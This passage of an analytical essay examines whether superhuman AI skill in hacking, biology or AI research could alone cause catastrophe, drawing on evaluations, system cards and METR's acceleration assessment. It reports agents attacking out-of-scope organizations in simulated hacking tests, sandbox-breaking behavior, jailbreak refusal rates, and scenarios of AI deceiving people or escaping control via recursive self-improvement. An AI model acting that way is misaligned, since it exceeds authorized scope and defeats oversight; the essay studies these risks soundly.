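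AISI got a less comforting result when it used other language models to simulate whole hacking tests, including outside companies that Astra was not supposed to touch. Astra attacked these companies more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. All the targets were imaginary, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions. Still, the two results together make it hard to predict from either test alone what Astra would do in a new setting.

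The incident matters to the sufficiency claim because the agents entered another organization's computers without being told to, so this stage did not require a malicious user. But their assignment was only to complete a test, a very limited aim, and entering other people's computers is only the first step in the earlier table on turning hacking skill into power.

### Eight months of evidence on the sufficiency claim

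Models with outstanding hacking skill have existed for about eight months. In that time there have been more flaws, more attacks and some serious disruption, but nothing close to existential-scale harm. No recorded AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people. This is evidence against the view, which very few people hold, that expert-level hacking leads quickly and almost automatically to disaster.

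It counts much less against the sufficiency claim. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such models bring a 20% chance of existential-scale harm each year and that they bring none. Eight months without such harm would have a probability of 86% in the first case and 100% in the second. After seeing those eight months, the person should lower the probability of the first case from 50% to 46%.

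Even that small change depends on people being able to use the models freely. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organizations at first. OpenAI released Astra to the public, but it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and reserves the most advanced hacking abilities for approved users. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But the attempts probably aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a persistent attacker should do worse.

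It is also unclear whether any model has met the claim's starting condition of doing the whole job of hacking better than the best specialists. Mozilla compared Mythos Preview with elite researchers only at finding flaws in software. Astra succeeded consistently on Zero Energy, but it had a head start and no human opponents. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's researchers on what a real attacker would still have to do, including getting into the network and avoiding or outpacing its defenders.

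These models are also good at things other than hacking. AISI sees their hacking ability as largely a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so if one of them did cause a much larger disaster, it would be hard to attribute that to hacking skill alone. The existing evidence fits RAND's view better, since the models have become very good at breaking into computers without gaining the factories, accomplices and independence from human upkeep that causing extinction would require. The evidence is less informative about permanent rule by a government that already has soldiers and officials, because such a government would try to keep its use of these models secret.

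The conditions that limited harm in 2026 may not last. If open models stay four to six months behind, the NCSC expects them to reach Astra's level of hacking during 2027. Anyone could then run such a model without its developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. Access would no longer be the main obstacle to harm, which would depend far more on how quickly people had repaired their systems.

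## Biology: from test scores to the laboratory

AISI can measure how often a model completes a full cyberattack against a simulated network, but nobody could ethically run the equivalent test in biology. Researchers instead test parts of the work and infer the rest. They give models exam questions, ask people to write plans with a model's help, and watch novices work with harmless materials in a laboratory. Models look most impressive on exam questions and least impressive in the laboratory.

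### Outscoring specialists on questions

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known evidence that models surpass human experts in biology. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical troubleshooting in the virology laboratory, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The questions include images. Specialists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

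Models passed that level quickly. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model OpenAI tested beat the average human on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions. The human average on those questions was 40%, which can't be compared directly with the specialists' 22.1%. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, about two and a half times the specialists' average. Even a Meta coding model that did no better than other open models roughly matched the experts.

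Specialists can average 22% on the test and still be good at virology, because it measures knowledge that helps with laboratory work but doesn't determine whether the work succeeds. Suppose a project ran into eight problems as hard as the test questions, and a wrong answer to any of them ruined it. Specialists with a 22.1% chance of solving each problem would finish about one project in 175,000, and a model with a 57.4% chance would finish about one in 85. But virologists finish projects all the time, because they can try again, ask colleagues and choose problems they know how to solve.

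Scores also depend on the format of the questions. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures and removed the answer options, so the models had to explain the problem themselves. All of them did worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, who scored 42%. In August 2025, the same models scored above the human average on one set of biology questions and below it on another.

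The automated scores have barely changed since April 2026. The table gives Anthropic's results for four of its models on the VCT and on two longer virology tasks done on a computer.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 48% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| First long task | 79% | 81% | 77% | 81% |
| Second long task | 91% | 94% | 91% | 87% |

Small differences between these scores mean very little, because a real improvement of a few points would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of answer style or test software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 explains that the model lost points on the long tasks partly because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that the scoring rewarded. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 on the VCT by 59% to 56%, but Anthropic later updated the software that runs the test, and this alone put Opus 5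 behind by 55% to 59%.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for parts of a virology project. The team gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

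Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hurt.

The partial results were more favorable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though it met the standard among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The team then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main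 result.

The trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

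However, the study would have clearly shown it if the models had let most beginners do a trained scientist's work. Instead, 73 of the 77 people with access to them failed. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn almost anyone into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence about rare individuals, who matter most if a harm can spread by itself and one success is enough. Five people in the study completed the core tasks without AI.

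Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. The models often gave participants incorrect details on the hardest tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a skilled person's hand movements. During the trial, the AI users came to find the models less helpful, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

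Heavier users did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Participants might have got more out of the same models with better training. The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make real work harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

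### Plans by trained biologists

Anthropic has tested newer models with more skilled users, but mostly in written exercises. To test Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with PhDs, but no experience with weapons or defending against them, 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, published laboratory procedure. Graders marked each plan out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

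The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those who used the still older Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Mythos Preview working alone, with extra software tools, averaged 4.0. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives average scores of 27% for the internet-only group and 68% for the model alone.

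These groups were small, and the newer Opus model did worse than the older one, so part of Mythos Preview's lead could be chance. More surprisingly, the model working alone did as well as or better than the typical biologist using it, so the biologists seem to have added little, at least for writing this kind of plan.

Nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best one had two critical failures. Plans averaged 4.3 failures across the 18 checks, so they passed about 76% of the checks on average. If the checks were equally hard and independent, the chance of passing all of them would be p^n, the formula from the debate over emergence, with p = 0.76 and n = 18.

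| Average critical failures | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 60% |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. On these assumptions, perfect plans would be very rare until the average was close to two, and then they would become common. Even with a perfect plan, someone would still have to do the laboratory work, and Anthropic points out that this procedure is hard for experts too.

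Mythos Preview did better on a task that a computer can score. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies, gives applicants and others a test in which they study a small set of measurements, predict how well other biological sequences will work and design better ones. The 57 people who had taken it since 2018 came from the top of the US job market for biologists skilled in machine learning. Compared with them, Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter for design and above the 90th percentile for prediction, but below the best person's score on each.

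Here a model outperformed most of a specified group of specialists on a specified task, but the task took people only two or three hours and was done entirely on a computer. The model's successor, Mythos 5.1, improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it more time and the reports from earlier attempts, so the standard results probably understate what the models can do. The results provide little evidence about whether a model could direct a research project that lasted months.

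### Two thresholds and a shifting definition

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them, with a serious risk of catastrophic harm. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare, world-leading experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole project without recruiting one.

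Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether any model meets CB-1, but it treats its leading models as if they do. It has reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for four models in a row, with varying confidence.

| Model | Released or announced in 2026 | Verdict on CB-2 | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Not reached | Weak at open-ended research and at telling good ideas from bad |
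| Mythos 5 | June | Not reached, but "much less clear" | Might replace top experts in a few areas |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Not reached | Modest gains, with serious weaknesses remaining |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Not reached | Modest gains, with poor judgment of what is new |

The definition of CB-2 changed between the first two rows. In April, it meant giving "significant help" toward weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic noticed that many models already met a literal reading of this definition by making scientists more productive, so in June it began asking whether a model could replace scarce experts. The new definition also refers to catastrophic harm without the comparison to COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to meet and the second makes it easier, so the April and June verdicts don't measure progress against the same threshold.

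The strongest evidence about Mythos 5 came from an exercise in defending a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

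If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two of six places one time in five, so this ranking isn't very surprising. The result fits Anthropic's reading that the model had eliminated the specialists' usual advantage. But no teams did the exercise without the model, so nobody measured how large that advantage was.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists were better at noticing subtle technical problems that the model had missed.

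Anthropic's case against CB-2 rests on weaknesses like these. Mythos 5 rarely came up with an approach that experts considered new. It tended to develop whatever idea the user proposed, sometimes after spotting a flaw in it, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses. It almost never invented references but sometimes misreported what real papers had found, an error that only someone who knows the subject is likely to catch.

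These judgments come from few people, who can disagree sharply. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's helpfulness to them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) agrees that the latest model has not reached CB-2. It quotes results from new exercises in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

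Mowshowitz is concerned that each model is a little better than the last, Anthropic concludes each time that the improvement isn't enough, and it hasn't made clear what result would be enough. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' usual failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Finding such a workaround would be a step change in the real-world sense, and it might not require a new model. Anthropic expects that a better harness could fix some of Mythos 5's problems, such as losing track of constraints during long sessions, but it found that Mythos 5.1's lack of new ideas persisted even when people worked hard to overcome it.

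Anthropic had set at least one numerical standard. In April, it decided it would take CB-2 ability seriously if at least a third of its expert testers, and no fewer than three, gave a model the top rating of 4, meaning help comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert had given any model that rating by the time of Mythos 5.1. But the standard applied to only one kind of test, and the crop exercise, which produced the strongest evidence, had no such standard.

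One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add intermediate warning levels between them. The argument for it is that even honest testers will tend to decide that a model falls short of CB-2, because they need to find only one missing ability to conclude that. Showing that a model has reached CB-2 requires evidence about an entire weapons project, which a company can't ethically carry out. Intermediate levels would depend on things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much correction its work needs. The company would commit in advance to adding safeguards when a model crossed each level.

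Anthropic already adds safeguards before a model reaches CB-2, but at its own discretion. When it launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these interventions by about 85%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further 40% drop from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which still blocks most biology research.

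Intermediate levels would make such decisions more predictable, but only if the tests stayed the same. The estimates of time saved ranged from 8.4 to 72.5 working days, and the largest was for a model earlier than Mythos 5.2, on a different task. A trigger based on days saved would depend at least as much on the choice of exercise as on the model. The proposal also leaves open where the levels should be. Still, a rough warning level on a fixed exercise would give an answer to Mowshowitz's question about what result would change the verdict, which the present system mostly fails to provide.

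### The physical bottleneck

Some scientists think expertise is the wrong thing to worry about, because the hardest part of biology is physical. Carnegie Mellon professor Eric Xing told CNN, in a story republished by Scripps News, that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. The pieces don't assemble themselves, he said. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. He added that if a good design were enough, designing drugs would be easy.

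A predicted protein structure is only an early step toward a medicine. Researchers still have to find out what a drug does in cells, animals and people, which takes time. An anonymous biologist argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (2026) that more intelligence would not remove this delay. A perfect drug for a disease may exist among the roughly 10^60 possible druglike molecules, but nobody could find it by reasoning alone, because living things are so complicated that people have to learn about them slowly, by experiment.

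The comparison probably overstates the protection. Much of the time and money spent on a new medicine goes into showing that it is safe and works better than existing treatments, and an attacker would not need to show either. But a drug company can run its trials openly, with thousands of volunteers and help from hospitals, while an attacker would have to work in secret and would get much less feedback about whether a design worked.

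Safety testers lack that feedback too. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs in its tests for Mythos 5 would work, so some of the plans that impressed its experts may fail.

### Users who already have laboratories

The physical bottleneck is much smaller for people who already have equipment and trained staff. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Staff in a state program would already have basic laboratory skills, but they could use a model to search the literature, compare options and fill gaps in their knowledge.

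Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a team's work on new weapons and materially raise its chances of success, even though the model falls short of CB-2. It also thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort would have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it. Anthropic had no indication that such states were making this a priority.

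The evidence about who gains most is mixed. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in subjects the user knew least about, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, chemists found instead that the model helped people more if they had more expertise. The results for Hong and colleagues' beginners, who could not easily judge the models' answers, fit the chemists' finding. So do the results of the crop exercise, in which even the generalists had PhDs and worked beside someone skilled at using AI. If that pattern holds, we can learn little about the most dangerous users from trials with beginners.

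This reply supports a real risk of catastrophic harm more than it does the sufficiency claim. A state program already has many of the experts a model might replace, so the model would have to supply the one ability the program could not get otherwise. Most states would also fear for their own people, and isolated communities would be as hard to reach as in RAND's pandemic scenario.

Others expect AI to get around the bottleneck. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told CNN that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that a system that had improved itself might use an automated laboratory without human help. Both were describing systems far more capable than today's. Larsen's scenario requires strategy and deception as well as biology, so it fits RAND's list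 of several conditions better than it fits the idea of a model with one great skill.

But automation could weaken the bottleneck sooner. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it was never trained to do. In a simulated test with a two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built for controlling robots. Anthropic's demonstrations include solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap, which are far simpler than weeks of delicate laboratory work. If robots learned to do that work reliably, a user's lack of practical skill would matter much less, and trials like Hong and colleagues' would no longer be very reassuring.

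## AI research: a single jump or a faster trend

A robot that could do laboratory work would remove one obstacle to misusing biology, but a model that surpassed the best AI researchers at their whole job could remove obstacles in many fields, because it could train successors that are better at other things. A successor could have the skills a superhuman hacker lacks, such as persuasion and long-range planning. Bostrom's argument that a system could use one skill to gain others applies best to AI research, so AI research is probably the strongest case for the sufficiency claim.

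AI research still fits the claim poorly. The harm would come from the AI's successors, which would be general systems. Training them takes far more chips than almost anyone has, so the "somebody" in the claim would have to be a large company, a government, or a model that had taken over a developer's computers. Someone would then have to misuse the successors or lose control of them.

AI companies take that last possibility seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a statement signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. The signatories say that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems."

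### The feedback argument

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how recursive self-improvement (RSI) might begin. A developer hands much of its coding and many of its experiments to its best model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at the work and takes on more of it, so the one after that arrives even sooner. Each round also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

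The outcome depends on how much time each round saves. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build and every later generation takes 80% as long as the one before:

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Mathematically, infinitely many generations would fit into five years, so the pattern would have to break at some point. If the savings instead halve each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the time per generation settles at just under eight months, and the pace of progress levels off at about 50% faster than at the start. A single discovery made without AI would put one model above the trend but leave the slope unchanged.

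Three things could limit the savings: computing power, experiments and judgement. A company has only so many chips, and a training run that takes a week still takes a week if an AI designed it. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. If AI makes a share f of the research s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

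overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if people worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. In this formula, that corresponds to a share of about 57%.

| Share of the research that AI speeds up | That share goes 4 times faster | 12 times faster | Takes no time at all |
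|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1.75 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 10.8 | 100 |

If the share stays at 57%, better tools help less and less, and no model could push the overall speed-up past 2.3 times. The large gains come from removing the last parts of the work that still have to wait for a person or a chip. Developers might therefore automate research gradually and see the pace jump near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz expects something like this, writing in *Claude Mythos #3* that automated AI research could be "sudden for all practical purposes even if it is continuous in some sense."

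### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback has started comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, and internal staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews.

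METR started with Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this against the other evidence it had seen, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures.

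The baseline period already includes most of the speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, so this would be a further acceleration. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. The top of METR's range is close to that pace. METR doesn't think AI has matched those researchers yet, so some of the acceleration may have come early.

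METR is confident that the change did not come from faster growth in training computation. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Taken literally, that estimate means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than twice. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

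Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, includes METR's admission that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had the evidence were very unsure how it fit together.

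Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave the 80% figure with almost no public support. The figure of 1.9 is better supported, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

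The estimate also covers only "well-specified tasks," which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* contrasts these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing a research direction is a messy task, and if models are improving more slowly at that kind of work, the index overstates how much faster they are becoming useful to researchers. METR also thinks the baseline may be too low, because Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher, the figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. But the estimate could also be too low, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

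Anthropic has committed to strengthening its security and internal monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In an August risk report, it said its models had not reached that point. METR reviewed a private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already reached that point. On METR's central figures, AI's share of the doubling would give a speed-up of about 1.8, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.8 and two.

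### Two readings of the same scores

Anthropic's progress can look like a single step if only publicly known models are counted. In April, Mythos Preview was well above the company's trend. In June, Anthropic stated that its successor, Mythos 5, was on the company's trend line, so that release gave no sign of further acceleration. The progress could be drawn as the old trend line, a jump at Mythos Preview, and then a second line parallel to the first.

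Mythos Preview's size could plausibly help explain such a jump. It was larger than the earlier Claude models, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and said that AI models of the time had given no significant help. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. If Anthropic is right, the feedback loop did not produce Mythos Preview, though the model could still have sped up later research.

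Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubted that the jump meant the field was progressing faster. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and compared them with other companies' models. By his account, Claude had consistently scored well below OpenAI's models and now scored slightly above them, so Anthropic had broken its own trend by catching up with its rivals. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether the comparison was meaningful.

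Mowshowitz thinks the jump was meaningful but still prefers to compare Claude with earlier versions of Claude. Claude had always scored lower than its rivals on the index because the index includes tests of things Claude is weak at. Mythos Preview presumably has the same weaknesses, so he considers its catching up with those rivals a real break in the trend and expects later models to keep the gain.

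Naam's reading resembles an effect that Benjamin Todd describes in companies' revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, without either company having to speed up. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep its pace once it was the larger company, and the same question applies to capability. Catching up can explain fast progress only until a company draws level, and on Naam's own account Claude had already done so by April.

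Anthropic later trained three more models, which it had not released when METR wrote its report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates the end of their training to July, August to September, and September to October. All three are better than any model the public had seen. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the single-step reading was valid for public models, but thinks nobody can defend it once these three are added to the chart.

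That may be right, but fitting a line with a bend in it can make a single jump look like a faster trend. Suppose Anthropic had finished a new model every two months after October 2025, and the April 2026 model jumped ahead by seven months' worth of ordinary progress, but the pace otherwise never changed. A line fitted with a bend at October 2025 would still have a slope after the bend about 1.7 times the old one. The table shows how many months ahead of the old trend the company would be under each interpretation.

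| Date | One seven-month jump, old pace | Pace 1.7 times the old one, no jump |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 | 2.8 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 4.2 |
| August 2026 | 7 | 7.0 |
| October 2026 | 7 | 8.4 |
| October 2027 | 7 | 16.8 |

In October 2026, the predictions from the single-jump and faster-trend readings are less than a month and a half apart, while the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch's index can equal half a year of progress. A year later, the predictions are almost ten months apart. Repeating the calculation as new models come out is another way to distinguish the two readings. If there was only one jump, the estimated acceleration should shrink from about 1.7 in October 2026 to about 1.4 a year later, because a fixed lead is spread over a longer period.

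The published estimates of the acceleration have risen. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, its document for Haiku 5.5 at 1.7, and METR at 1.9, all within a few months. This favors a faster trend over a single jump, though not conclusively. The three unreleased models finished training within about four months of one another, so they might all depend on the same new discovery. In that case Anthropic would have made two jumps, and a second jump so soon after the first would begin to look like a faster trend.

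### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

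Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but two measurements can't show whether progress is speeding up, because a straight line fits any two points. People also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they chose harder ones in October than in March, the real improvement was larger. Agents still can't complete most long projects without help. An agent with a 46% chance of success at each of five independent tasks would complete all five about 2% of the time, compared with 0.06% at the March success rate.

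By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26% of the company's research work. Even if that work took no time, the formula for bottlenecks gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.35 times. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. Todd, extrapolating from the company's internal data, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But automation can stall on the last few tasks, which matter most for speed.

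Less reliable measures give larger numbers. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher could do. With the 57% share from Redwood's estimate, doubling people's speed would make AI progress about 40% faster, so the eightfold rise in code might correspond to a gain of about that size.

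Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With the same 57% share, this would make progress 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. The agreement is probably a coincidence. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it, which METR later said had happened.

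In a December 2026 essay on measuring model capabilities, Jared Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. This supports the feedback argument, since an AI researcher would produce better algorithms. If progress came mostly from buying more chips, better researchers would make little difference. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better algorithm means running many experiments. A shortage of chips could therefore slow research even by a model that was better than every human researcher.

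METR saw no sign that computing power, data or algorithms would seriously slow Anthropic in the following 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. It also did not find a model that does the whole job of AI research better than the best specialists. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. No model has therefore met the sufficiency claim's starting condition in AI research. The claim could still become relevant quickly, because models that only assist researchers may already be shortening the time until a model meets that condition.

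### Scores that would favor each reading

Results from the next year of models should settle much of the dispute over whether the recent gains were a single jump or the start of a faster trend. If they were a single jump, the top score on Epoch's index should keep rising from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 at the earlier rate of 14 points a year. If the trend is now faster, and Epoch's index reflects the same 1.9-fold acceleration as Anthropic's, the top score should rise by about 27 points a year.

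The table adds two other possibilities. In one, a new ten-point jump occurs in March, and then the old pace resumes. In the other, the feedback keeps getting stronger, and each four-month gain is a third larger than the last.

| | March 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 179 | 183 | 188 |
| Old pace after another jump | 184 | 189 | 193 |
| Steady pace, 1.9 times the old one | 183 | 192 | 201 |
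| Strengthening feedback | 183 | 195 | 210 |

A score of 183 in March would therefore be weak evidence either way, since the predictions in three of the four rows are close to it. By November, a record near 188 would favor the single jump, and one near 201 would favor the faster trend. Scores from several models would be better evidence than a score from one. If each score is typically off by about two points, four models spread evenly over six months would give the slope only to within about ten points a year either way. Spreading them over a full year would reduce that margin to about five, enough to distinguish 14 points a year from 27.

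These forecasts assume that developers release their best models promptly. Epoch mostly scores models after their release, while much of the evidence for a faster trend at Anthropic comes from models it had not yet released. If companies waited longer to release their strongest models, public scores could keep rising at close to the old pace while progress inside the companies sped up. To rule this out, companies would have to publish the scores and training completion date of every model, including those they never release.

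## Checks that separate a capability shift from a benchmark gain

Even if companies published every score, people would still have to work out whether a new record came from a better model or from something about the test. Seven checks help, and it makes sense to run the easiest first. If a gain fails an early check, it may be much smaller than it looks. One that passes the early checks but fails the last two is probably real, but it hasn't yet changed much outside the test.

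### A sound test that the model hasn't seen

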